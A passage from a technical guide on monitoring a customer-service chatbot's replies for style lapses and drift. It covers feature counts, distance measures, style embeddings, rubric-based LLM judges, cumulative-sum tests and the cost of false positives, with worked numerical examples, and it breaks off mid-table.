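Counting many small features gives a fuller picture of style than setting a few limits. The oldest and best known of these features are function words, such as "the", "of" and "you", which hold sentences together and depend little on the topic. Their use as a measure of style comes from the study of disputed authorship. In 1963 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published an analysis of the Federalist Papers, essays defending the proposed US constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had each been named as the author of some of the same essays. Both men wrote about the same subjects, so topic words did little to distinguish them, but Hamilton used "upon" far more often than Madison.

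In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) count features that matter more in customer service. They use simple programs for questions, message length and capitals, and short word lists for hedges, politeness, filler words and internet acronyms. They applied these counters to simulated customers, but the counters would also work on an assistant's replies.

A concrete style vector, meaning a list of numbers that describes one message, comes from Brandt (2025), in *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots*. The study concerns chatbots that imitate their users, and the tension between matching a user (synchrony) and sounding consistent from one message to the next (stability). The vector has eight features:

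- **Informality**, as scored by a trained language model.
- **Sentiment**, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), which a program called VADER computes from a word list and a set of rules.
- **Average sentence length**, in words.
- **Readability**, on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which combines sentence length with syllables per word.
- **Social language**, the prevalence of words such as "friend" and "talk".
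- **Cognitive language**, the prevalence of words such as "think" and "reason".
- **Affective language**, the prevalence of words such as "happy" and "fear".
- **Function-word ratio**, the share of all words that are function words.

Brandt built the profile from 1,221 messages written by a chatbot with fixed style instructions, converting each feature to a z-score, the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. The eight features do not include formatting, emoji, politeness or total length. The shop's insulting reply has short sentences and easy words, so it might be close to the profile. The sentiment feature could even skew the filter's result if the word list treats "genius" as praise.

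Brandt also compared this vector with an older measure of how well a chatbot matches its user, based on function words. The correlation between the two over 2,470 turns was 0.062. Brandt takes this as a sign that the vector captures much that function words miss, which may be true. But a correlation so close to zero also means that two reasonable measures of stylistic similarity hardly agree, so an operator should check any such measure against the judgment of its own staff.

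### Distance from the profile

The filter has to combine the features into one number. Suppose the shop measures three of them on a new reply, with these invented values:

| Feature | Profile average | Standard deviation | New reply | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 14 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| Function-word ratio | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Sentiment | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |

If the features are uncorrelated, the squared distance from the profile is the sum of the squared z-scores:

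d² = 4² + 0.5² + 1² = 16 + 0.25 + 1 = 17.25.

If each feature also follows a normal distribution, d² for approved replies follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Only 0.1% of values from that distribution exceed 16.27, so a filter with this limit would flag the reply, whose d² is 17.25. The long sentences are the main reason, since they contribute 16 of the 17.25 points.

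The calculation assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, that the shop has enough approved replies to estimate each feature's average and spread, and that the new reply comes from the same situation as those replies. A flag means only that the reply is unusual, and it might be unusually good.

**Correlated features.** Brandt's vector contains both sentence length and readability, although readability is partly calculated from sentence length. Suppose the two have a correlation ρ of −0.9 in the shop's replies. A reply with long sentences (z = 3) and correspondingly poor readability (z = −3) gets a squared distance of 18 from the simple sum, above the 99.9% point for two features, which is 13.82. But the sum has counted much the same departure twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For two features,

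d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²),

which gives about 9.5, so the reply passes. The correction also works in the other direction. A reply with long sentences (z = 2) that is nevertheless unusually easy to read (z = 2) scores only 8 in the simple sum but 80 after the correction, because almost no approved reply combines the two.

The chi-square limit of 16.27 can flag too many replies when a feature is not normally distributed. Suppose 5% of approved replies contain one exclamation mark and the rest contain none. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so a single exclamation mark has a z-score of about 4.4. Its square, about 19, exceeds the limit even without the other features. The filter would then flag at least 5% of approved replies instead of the expected 0.1%. The shop can avoid relying on the chi-square distribution by taking the limit from the distances of approved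 replies it set aside.

Using too many features can hide a large deviation in one of them. With all eight of Brandt's features, the 99.9% point rises to 26.12. If the other five had typical squared z-scores of about 1 each, the reply in the table would total about 22 and pass, despite its very long sentences. An operator that cares about one feature should set a separate limit for it.

The ratio is also unreliable for short replies. In a 15-word reply, one more function word raises it by almost 0.07, or 1.7 standard deviations, based on the table.

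Brandt mostly compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. This does not suit a filter that uses the same z-scores, because z-scoring makes the profile's average zero on every feature, and a vector of zeros has no direction from which to measure an angle. Such a filter can use distance from zero instead.

### Style embeddings

Counted features miss any aspect of style that nobody thought to count. A style embedding is a vector that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from the whole text. The encoder is trained on pairs of texts to give similar texts nearby vectors and different texts distant ones. In the simplest training scheme, two texts count as similar if they have the same author. But authors tend to return to the same topics, so the encoder can succeed by recognising topic rather than style.

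Two encoders try to separate style from topic in different ways. Anna Wegmann and colleagues trained theirs, which some later work calls CISR, on Reddit posts. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), they used the conversation or forum that a post came from as a stand-in for its topic. This let them pair texts by one author on different topics, so that topic was no longer a reliable clue. The StyleDistance team instead had a language model write examples with the same content in different styles and different content in the same style.

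*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets. In one test, an encoder has to match texts by style while ignoring a decoy on the same topic. StyleDistance succeeded on 44% of the items and CISR on 34%, compared with 15% for a general-purpose encoder of the kind that RAG applications use for search. Part of StyleDistance's lead probably came from having been trained on some of the benchmark's data. Topic still has a strong influence on even the best result.

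No encoder was best on every test. LUAR, which learns from authorship without controlling for topic, was much better than StyleDistance at finding other texts by a given author, a task in which topic often helps. For a shop whose replies all concern orders and returns, an encoder that ignores topic is the safer choice.

The filter can use an encoder to compare the vector of a new reply with those of approved replies for the same situation. The similarity score depends on which encoder is used. Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, built a bot that poses as an ordinary user and measured how closely its messages resembled those of real users on two forums. The average similarities were 0.73 and 0.68 with StyleDistance, but 0.23 and 0.02 with Wegmann's encoder for the same messages. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore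 accept a message with the average score on either forum if the filter used StyleDistance, and reject it if the filter used Wegmann's encoder.

An operator also can't tell from a similarity score of 0.73 alone whether the bot blended in, because real users might resemble each other more closely than that. The shop should first compute the similarities among its own approved replies, then express a new reply's score as a percentile of those. It has to repeat this whenever it changes the encoder.

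### Judges with a written rubric

Of the four methods, an LLM judge is the most likely to catch the insulting reply, because it can recognise sarcasm that contains no banned word and leaves the counts unchanged. But it may judge something other than style. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) includes a prompt for a single score from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and style together, so a rude but accurate reply could score well. Under the paper's second prompt, the judge decides only whether the response reflects a described style, and should answer "no" only if the style is clearly missing. This should produce few false positives but miss partial lapses.

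*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) uses a more careful prompt. It describes the target style, supplies a reference answer, defines what each score means, and tells the judge to ignore factual correctness. *Empathic Prompting* (2025) breaks each criterion into three checks and ties the score to how many of them the response satisfies. Following these examples, the shop might ask its judge:

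1. Does the reply treat the customer with respect, without sarcasm or insults?
2. Does it use plain words, without slang or legal language of its own?
3. Does it acknowledge a problem the customer has reported before giving instructions?
4. Do its length and layout resemble the approved examples for this situation?

The prompt should instruct the judge to ignore whether the policy is correct and to quote the words that led to each "no". Separate answers are easier to check than a single score such as 6, and the operator can block a reply that fails the first question but only record one that fails the fourth.

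*CLASE* (2026) evaluates Chinese legal writing. It combines counted features with a judge that learns from pairs of good and bad examples built from authentic legal documents. The shop could make similar pairs by having a model rewrite approved replies in a rude or rambling way without changing their content, so that the two versions differ only in style.

Style judges seem more reliable on obvious faults than on subtle ones. In *ConvoDrift* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with the majority of human annotators on whether the tone of a conversation had changed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.888. Konnelly and colleagues cite earlier work on a subtler task, in which the best judge recognised the role a speaker was playing about 69% of the time, compared with 91% for people. People also disagree with one another. When five annotators rated rewritten dialogue in *Structured Style-Rewrite with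 Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), their agreement on naturalness was only 0.561 on Krippendorff's alpha.

A judge is also slower and more expensive than an embedding, and not always better. In a small test of finding texts by the same author, Rivera Soto and colleagues report that LUAR ranked a correct text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, and used less than 1/750 of the computation. However, Rivera Soto helped build LUAR, and recognising an author is a different task from recognising rudeness. The shop could sensibly apply rules and distances to every reply and use the judge only for unusual replies and a sample of ordinary-looking ones, to check for sarcasm.

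### Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs in production on customer-facing assistants. At the output stage, a language model reads the response along with a list of expected characteristics and permitted actions and a list of prohibited behaviour, which includes policy violations, disclosure of confidential information and claims to abilities the assistant lacks. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answers with a single token, allow or block.

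Despite its name, the filter mainly enforces what the assistant may do. The test data for the output stage include poems, code and opinions from assistants meant for banking or travel, so the filter would probably have stopped the poem by DPD's chatbot. A rude answer about returns would probably pass because it is on topic, unless the operator included courtesy among the expected characteristics. The published results do not measure how well including courtesy would work.

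Pal and colleagues compared several ways of describing the persona. The results combine user requests and assistant responses:

| Description given to the model | Violations missed | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| List of what is expected | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after studying errors | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| List of what is prohibited | 49.0% | 8.7% |
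| Revised list of what is expected, plus prohibited list | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The prohibited list did badly on its own because nobody can list every irrelevant thing an assistant might say. Adding it to the revised list caught more violations but more than doubled the false positives. The comparison is biased towards the list of what is expected, because the team based the test labels on it. Still, the result fits what happens with banned words and suggests that a style rubric should describe good replies as well as bad ones. In production, Pal and colleagues report a false-positive rate below 1%.

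### Acceptable responses that look like violations

A claim checker's false positives are mostly misreadings, but a style filter can measure a reply correctly and still be wrong to flag it when the reply had a good reason to differ from the expected style.

If a customer writes in German, a German reply will differ from an English profile on almost every measure. Brandt's word lists and trained models are built for English, and a program that counts words by splitting at spaces would find only a few words in a long Japanese reply. Multilingual encoders are not yet dependable. On texts in six other European languages, Rivera Soto and colleagues found that the English version of StyleDistance averaged 58 points and the multilingual version 37, though the ranking of encoders changed with how the test handled long texts. It is safest to keep a separate profile for each language and to use a judge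 for languages in which the shop has few approved replies.

Someone asking about a bereavement fare should not receive the cheerful tone of an ordinary booking reply. A suitable answer will be unusually sombre, so a filter with a single style profile will flag it. But the filter cannot excuse every change of tone when a user is upset, because some changes are faults. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research in which chatbots temporarily mirrored a user's negative tone. The operator needs approved examples of replies to distressed customers, and people may have to write them because a model's usual output could lack suitable ones. The models in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* did not detectably change the length of their replies or their use of conciliatory phrases when users sounded frustrated.

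A customer may ask for a shorter answer or simpler words, and a reply that complies will depart from the expected style profile. The filter should therefore take the customer's request as input and relax its limits on length and readability. It should keep other limits, such as a ban on swearing, because some requests are unacceptable. Ashley Beauchamp, for example, asked DPD's chatbot to swear. A user's informal style can also shift a chatbot's tone without any request. In Brandt's example, a user writes "lol ok nvm. u good?" A chatbot that copies the user's style replies in slang, while one that limits each change of style answers "Haha, of course" and continues in its normal voice. The shop could accept the second reply and flag the first.

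A reply may quote a customer's angry words or a clause from the warranty. If the long sentences in the distance example came from such a clause, the flag would be a mistake. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a program that rewrites messages in new styles. It masks quoted text, code, web addresses and numbers before the rewrite and restores them afterwards. A filter can mask the same items before it measures style, but it should mask a quotation only if the words appear in the customer's message or the shop's documents. It should still apply the ban on insults to the full reply, because a model could otherwise insult the customer inside quotation marks.

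## Detecting style drift across conversations and model updates

Suppose the shop's approved replies average 14 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 3, and a model update raises the average to 15. A single reply averaging 15 words per sentence is only a third of a standard deviation above the old average, so no sensible filter would flag it. But over 400 replies, chance typically moves the average by only about 3 ÷ √400 = 0.15 words. A one-word rise is more than six times that, so it is almost certainly real.

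Finding out why the average moved is harder. There are three common causes, and each leaves a different pattern:

- **A long conversation.** Late replies differ from early ones in the same conversation, whatever the date.
- **A changed prompt or model.** The shift starts on a particular date and affects first replies too.
- **A changed mix of users.** The overall average moves, but replies to the same kind of question stay as they were.

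To tell these apart, the shop has to store each reply with its position in the conversation, the date, the prompt and model versions, and the type of question.

### Drift within a long conversation

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied long conversations with coding assistants. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. The team copied a session at a chosen point, put a question to a model in the copy, and then discarded the copy, so the test never disturbed the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. They measured the answers in three ways:

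- **Judge-scored probes.** Twenty-five questions invite the model to talk about itself, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each answer from 0 (a plain statement of preference) to 3 (an assistant's usual disclaimer that it has no preferences). The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average after the real session. The main results use the five questions about coding.
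- **Format tests.** The model must answer with one word, one command without any introduction, one sentence, or an exact piece of JSON. A program checks the output.
- **A fingerprint of six numbers.** These are hedging phrases per 100 characters, expressive phrases per 100 characters, whether the answer names a specific favourite without hedging, em dashes, paragraph breaks, and the logarithm of the length.

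On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models had a drift gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. Factual questions such as "What is 7 times 8?" produced no gap in 21 of the 22 models tested on them. A Claude model wrote the transcript, so for most of the 23 models the result measures how readily they pick up another model's style.

The drift began early. In a closer test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. A monitor that checks only very long conversations could therefore miss when the style changes. Compaction, in which the program condenses older messages to save space, did not reset the drift, and the gap changed by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions.

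Opus 4.1 was less stable than its gap suggests. It scored only 0.88 after filler, so it already stated preferences freely and its score had little room to fall. In the command test, its answers were typically seven to ten times as long after real sessions as after filler, and it broke the format 17.5 percentage points more often. Responses drifted less on exact requirements than on loose ones. At one late point in the session, Sonnet 4.6's answers in the command test were 13.8 times as long as after filler, but its one-word and JSON answers did not change in length.

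The fingerprint's main pattern of variation agreed with the judge's scores. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures depend heavily on hedging and stated preferences. A shop would also need different phrase lists, because "I don't have your order number" would count as a hedge under the current ones.

The size of the drift depended on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.165 according to the main judge, but judges from five model families gave averages from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. Small samples were also unreliable. DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00 in a test with five answers per condition, some of them lost to a technical fault, and 0.44 in a repeat with 125. Tests of newer models in September 2026 gave gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

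A short reminder that the assistant has no preferences and an example of the required format together raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Stating the instructions before the session and again just before the question worked about as well, with an average of 2.99.

### Changes of tone that the user requested

*ConvoDrift* contains 15,727 synthetic conversations in which a user asks for a text, such as an email or a social media post, and then requests five revisions. Each turn is labeled for drift (whether the user asked for a new tone) and direction (whether the response became more casual, more formal or neither). Consecutive responses shared 37% of their distinct words when the user asked for a new tone and 55% when the user did not. Their meaning stayed close throughout, with an average embedding similarity of 0.90.

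The label "drift" applies when an assistant changes style on request, such as rewriting an email formally, but not when it turns casual without being asked. A filter trained on this label would therefore learn to flag style changes that users asked for. Gemini 3 Flash's close agreement with people on the label mainly measures how well it recognises a request.

Together, the two labels come closer to identifying faults. A change of direction without a request suggests unwanted drift, while a request without a change suggests that the assistant ignored the user. Even the combination is unreliable. In one published example, the user asks for a nature metaphor, which the dataset labels as a request for a new tone. The assistant supplies the metaphor and keeps its tone, so the combined labels would wrongly count the response as a failure. The six-turn conversations are also too short to contain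 slow drift.

### The cumulative-sum test

The shop can watch for drift as replies come in with a test that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of small departures from the style profile:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k).

Here z_t is the z-score of response t on some feature, such as sentence length. The allowance k is subtracted each time so that ordinary variation does not build up. The total starts at 0, never falls below 0, and raises an alarm when it reaches a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, ten invented responses might give:

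| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

No response is more than two standard deviations from the average, but the total passes 5 at response 10. The last time the total was zero before the alarm gives an estimate of when the change began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies this rule to suspicious prompts. In this example the change began at response 3, so the shop can check its records for an update at that time.

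After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, each response adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total on average, so the total takes about ten responses to reach 5. A standard approximation for the average number of responses before an alarm is

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²), with Δ = shift − k and b = h + 1.166.

This gives an average of 10.3 responses before an alarm for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 86 for the rise from 14 to 15 words per sentence. With no shift, the average is 938, which is the false-alarm interval. Adding a second total that uses −z_t would also catch falls, but running both roughly halves the false-alarm interval.

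For a shop that sends 10,000 replies a day, an interval of 938 replies means about eleven false alarms daily. Raising the limit makes them less frequent but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off with a cumulative-sum monitor for clinical risk models. Doubling the limit lengthened the false-alarm interval from 10 windows of data to 52. However, the median delay rose from zero windows to two, and the monitor caught 38 of 48 shifts instead of 41.

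The shop could also apply the test to the average of each batch of 100 replies. If the replies are independent, averaging reduces the standard deviation tenfold, so the one-word rise becomes a shift of 3.3 standard deviations. The test then detects the rise after about two batches and raises a false alarm only about once every nine days.

However, replies within a conversation are not independent. A bereaved customer, for example, may receive ten sombre replies in a row. At the extreme, all ten replies in each conversation have the same z-score. Any conversation at least one standard deviation above average then adds 5 or more to the total and sets off the alarm. About one conversation in six is that far above average, so a false alarm occurs at least once every 60 or so replies instead of every 938. Ten independent replies would average that high less than once in a thousand.

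*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the test remains consistent when observations depend on one another. Consistency is a long-run property, however, and does not keep the interval between false alarms the same for a given limit. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing instead for a change in how each score relates to the ones before it. It is simpler to average the scores within each conversation and choose the limit by replaying several weeks of ordinary conversations in their original order.

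### Comparing two versions of a model

Before a planned update, the shop can send the same prompts to the old and new versions and compare the answers. It should also run the old version twice, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures this variation by comparing the length of repeated answers and the words they share. A difference between versions matters only if it is larger than the difference between the old version's two runs.

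One useful measure is how far the versions differ in their use of function words. Let p and q be a word's share of all function words in the old and new responses, and let m be the average of p and q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m),

summed over all the function words. It is zero if the two versions use them in identical proportions. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, computed it for three methods of making Qwen3-8B, a small open model, more creative:

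| | Original | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
| Responses with a list | 43% | 0.5% | 86% | 8% |
| Function-word divergence from original | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

Albalak and colleagues conclude from the low function-word divergence that creative priming changed what the model said more than how it wrote. But the model's sentences became about 60% longer and most of its lists disappeared, which any customer would notice. Function-word divergence should therefore be used alongside counts of length and formatting. The measure also needs plenty of text. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compared models from 2024 and 2026 only on health misinformation, used samples of 10,000 words, or 125 shop replies of 80 words each.

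None of these numbers describes the change in words that the shop's staff could discuss. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, present a method that does:

1. Sort the prompts into groups on similar subjects and have both models answer each prompt.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to state how the two models differ.
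3. Give a second language model that statement and a new answer, without revealing which model wrote it. It scores how well the answer fits the description of each model.
4. Keep the statement only if the scores separate the two models in a statistical test. A correction for testing many statements limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

Pope and colleagues gave a model 36 personalities through its prompt, and the method recovered every one. They then tried it on three real modifications. After ten facts were edited in Llama 3 8B, the model often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the facts concerned Albania's capital. A benchmark of yes-or-no questions had shown almost no change. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed from its base model in many ways, and 108 of 135 statements passed the test.

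The third model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 statements about its personality passed. On prompts that asked it to complete facts about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 statements passed, but their average AUROC was only 0.59, too low to justify flagging any single answer.

Each statement costs about nine cents to generate and test. A statement that passes may still be partly wrong, because it often combines several differences and the test checks only whether the whole statement helps to tell the models apart. The method can also miss changes that the prompts do not bring out, so the shop should use real customer questions and include some saved conversations cut off at a late turn.

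If a language model judges the style, the shop must keep the judge's version fixed during the comparison. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had different versions of the same models review research papers. Under one set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. Changing the instructions moved a model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points. A new judge could similarly report drift when the style of the replies has not changed, so the shop should have it rescore a sample of old replies before using it.

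Once the shop has accepted a new model, it has to recalibrate its monitor. In a test of a different kind of monitor, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced one model with a smaller one. The miss rate was 16.4% with limits set on the old model's scores and 9.9% with limits set on the new model's, against a target of 10%. The shop should still keep its original style profile for comparison, because small changes could add up unnoticed if it replaced the profile at every update.

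### Separating style from what customers ask

A change in what customers ask can change the average style of replies even when the assistant has not changed. Suppose that in May the shop's replies are again half apologies averaging 40 words and half instructions averaging 160, for an overall average of 100. In June a courier strike raises the share of apologies to three-quarters, and a model update lengthens instructions to 180 words. The overall average falls to 75, so the assistant seems to have become briefer even though its instructions are longer.

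To separate the two effects, let w and m be the share and average length of each type of reply in May, and w′ and m′ the same quantities in June. Then

change in average = Σ (w′ − w)·m + Σ w′·(m′ − m).

The first sum, −30 words, comes from the change in what customers asked, and the second, +5 words, from the change in how the assistant answered. The cumulative-sum test similarly avoids the problem if each z-score compares a reply with approved replies of the same type.

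The customers within a type may change too. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) dealt with the same problem in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, which analyzed 14,262 papers published since 1982 at a conference on human–computer interaction. They used function words to separate style from subject matter, and compared papers by the same authors to separate changes in writing from changes in who was writing. The shop could similarly compare replies to the same customers before and after an update.

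Kosch and colleagues also found that the shift towards longer words began before any of the writers could have used a language model, although such models may have sped it up. Before blaming an update for a change in its replies, the shop should check whether they were already changing in the weeks before the update.

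## Setting thresholds and counting the cost of false positives

Most of the checks described so far produce a score, and the operator has to choose the threshold above which a response is flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more acceptable responses. Whether lowering it is worthwhile depends mostly on how common violations are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

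### From a false-positive rate to a number of flags

Suppose the shop sends 10,000 responses, and 5% of them contain an unsupported claim. Its filter has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 7%, which would compare well with most published results.

| | Unsupported claim | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 665 | 1,065 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,835 | 8,935 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

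Precision is 400 ÷ 1,065, or about 38%, so roughly five of every eight flags are wrong. For a base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F).

The same filter would have a precision of 92% on a benchmark where half the responses are violations, 56% at a base rate of 10%, and 10% at a base rate of 1%. To reach a precision of 80% on the shop's traffic without losing recall, the filter would have to cut its false-positive rate from 7% to about 1%.

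By the same formula, the ratio of correct flags to wrong ones is b ÷ (1 − b) times R ÷ F. The operator can't choose the first factor, but can compare checkers' precision using R ÷ F, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for invented or inaccurate references in academic papers. The simplest only checks whether a reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for publications, leads to a record. It had the lowest false-positive rate of the independent tools, 4.3%, but caught only 22% of the bad references. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 5.0% and caught 48%. If 2% of references are bad, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic, precision is 9% for the DOI check and 16% for Gemini.

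*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measures how far precision can fall when a detector moves to new data. The detector identifies economic announcements from sudden moves in the price of US stock futures. On scheduled Federal Reserve meeting dates, when every candidate was a real announcement, it made no false detections. On a set of business days of which only about 10% had a real announcement, 82% of its detections were false, a precision of 18.3%. Averaging its precision on two easier sets, including the Fed dates, would have predicted 95.5%.

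The formula predicted 17.7%, but Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on the new data in it. Recall had also fallen, from 90% on the Federal Reserve's dates to, by their counts, about 66% on the harder set. Recall and false-positive rates carry over to new data better than precision does, but only while the items being checked stay similar.

An operator can use the same arithmetic to apply published results to their own traffic. On TRIVIA+, the Claude judge that Chen and colleagues ran had a recall of 82%, a false-positive rate of about 29% and a precision of 60%. On the shop's 10,000 responses, a judge with the same recall and false-positive rate would catch about 410 violations and flag about 2,790 acceptable responses, for a precision of 13%. The shop's questions may well be easier than those in TRIVIA+, so the judge might do better there than this estimate suggests.

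A threshold that meets a minimum precision on a benchmark can still produce mostly false positives when violations are rarer. Goswami and Kurra chose the threshold with the best F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70. On summaries, where half the examples were violations, this gave a precision of 0.71, which implies a false-positive rate of 34%. If only 5% of the examples were violations, the precision would be about 0.12.

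### How false positives add up

Claim checkers, like the entailment models that score sentence by sentence, raise more false alarms on longer responses. If an acceptable response contains twelve claims and the checker wrongly flags each with an independent probability of 2%, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%.

A response with four claims has only a 7.8% chance of having at least one wrongly flagged. Keeping that chance at 7% for a response with twelve claims would require a checker that wrongly flags only about 0.6% of claims.

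In practice, errors tend to cluster within responses. If the checker got either every claim in a response wrong or none, only 2% of acceptable responses would receive a false flag. A case between the extremes is more realistic. Suppose one response in ten has wording that the checker handles poorly, and the checker wrongly flags each claim in those responses independently with a probability of 20%. If it makes no false flags elsewhere, the average rate per claim is still 2%, but the share of responses with a false flag is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹²), or about 9.3%.

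Clustered errors often have a single cause that the operator can fix. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 13% for a numerical-error detector on a sample that people had checked. In six of the seven false positives, the model had copied a figure correctly but written it in the form "$X million", which the detector did not handle. Adding support for that format would have cut the rate to about 2%.

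A technical failure can also cause many false positives at once. Kim and colleagues point out that some reference checkers treat a failed database lookup as proof that no record exists. If the shop's search service stopped responding, a filter built this way would flag every factual reply. The filter should report a failed search separately from a search that finds no record.

A single unsupported promise makes a response a violation, so the filter has to act when any one claim is flagged. But when several checkers examine the same claim, the operator can require more than one of them to flag it. Kim and colleagues had twelve language models check each reference. Flagging a reference when any one model flagged it caught 99.5% of the bad references but also flagged 88% of the good ones. Requiring flags from seven models lowered these figures to 78% and 19%. Given the models' individual false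 positive rates, the first rule would have flagged more than 99% of the good references if their errors were independent, so the models must tend to flag the same good references.

Adding a style check makes false flags more likely. If it wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses, independently of the claim checker, the combined rate for a twelve-claim response rises from 21.5% to about 25%. The increase is smaller if both checks tend to wrongly flag the same responses, such as long replies that contain more claims and also exceed the style filter's length limit. The shop should log the two kinds of flag separately, since a combined rate doesn't show which check to adjust.

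### What each mistake costs

A false positive withholds or delays a correct answer to a customer and takes up staff time. If staff review every flag and take three minutes on each, the 1,065 flags take 53 hours, of which 33 go on replies that were fine. If the filter instead adds a warning to the reply, customers have good reason to stop reading the warnings, because five of every eight are wrong. If half of them do, the filter protects customers from only 40% of violations instead of 80%.

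A violation that the filter doesn't catch can cause a customer to miss a return deadline, oblige the shop to honour a refund it never meant to offer, or lead to damages and legal fees, as it did for Air Canada. The harm varies much more than the harm from a false positive. Most wrong replies probably do little harm because the customer never acts on them, but a few do a great deal.

Let C_FP be the average cost of flagging an acceptable response, C_FN the average cost of passing a violation, and p the probability that a particular response is a violation. Flagging the response has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

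p·C_FN > (1 − p)·C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false positive costs $2 and a miss costs $38, the threshold is a 2 ÷ (2 + 38), or 0.05, probability that the response is unacceptable. The filter should then flag even a response that is 94% likely to be acceptable.

Sending all 10,000 responses unchecked would cost $19,000 (500 misses at $38 each). Flagging all of them would cost the same (9,500 false flags at $2 each). The filter in the first table makes 665 false flags and 100 misses, which together cost $5,130.

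The rule assumes that a correct flag costs nothing and prevents the whole harm. If reviewing each flag costs r, and wrongly withholding a good reply costs a further L, the threshold becomes (r + L) ÷ (L + C_FN). With r and L each $1 and a miss still at $38, the threshold is 0.051, so the correction matters only when a miss costs little.

One threshold will rarely suit every kind of violation. A wrong price or deadline justifies a very low threshold, but a reply that is slightly too long does almost no harm, so the style filter should flag it only when nearly certain.

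Costs also help the operator choose between checkers that look equally good. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared a general language model, GPT-6 Sol, with several decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each instead of writing text. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol and two of the decision models all had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%. This is the average of recall and the share of acceptable responses passed. If their rates held on the shop's 10,000 responses, the results would be very different:

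| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Violations missed | Acceptable responses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 158 | 304 | 53% |
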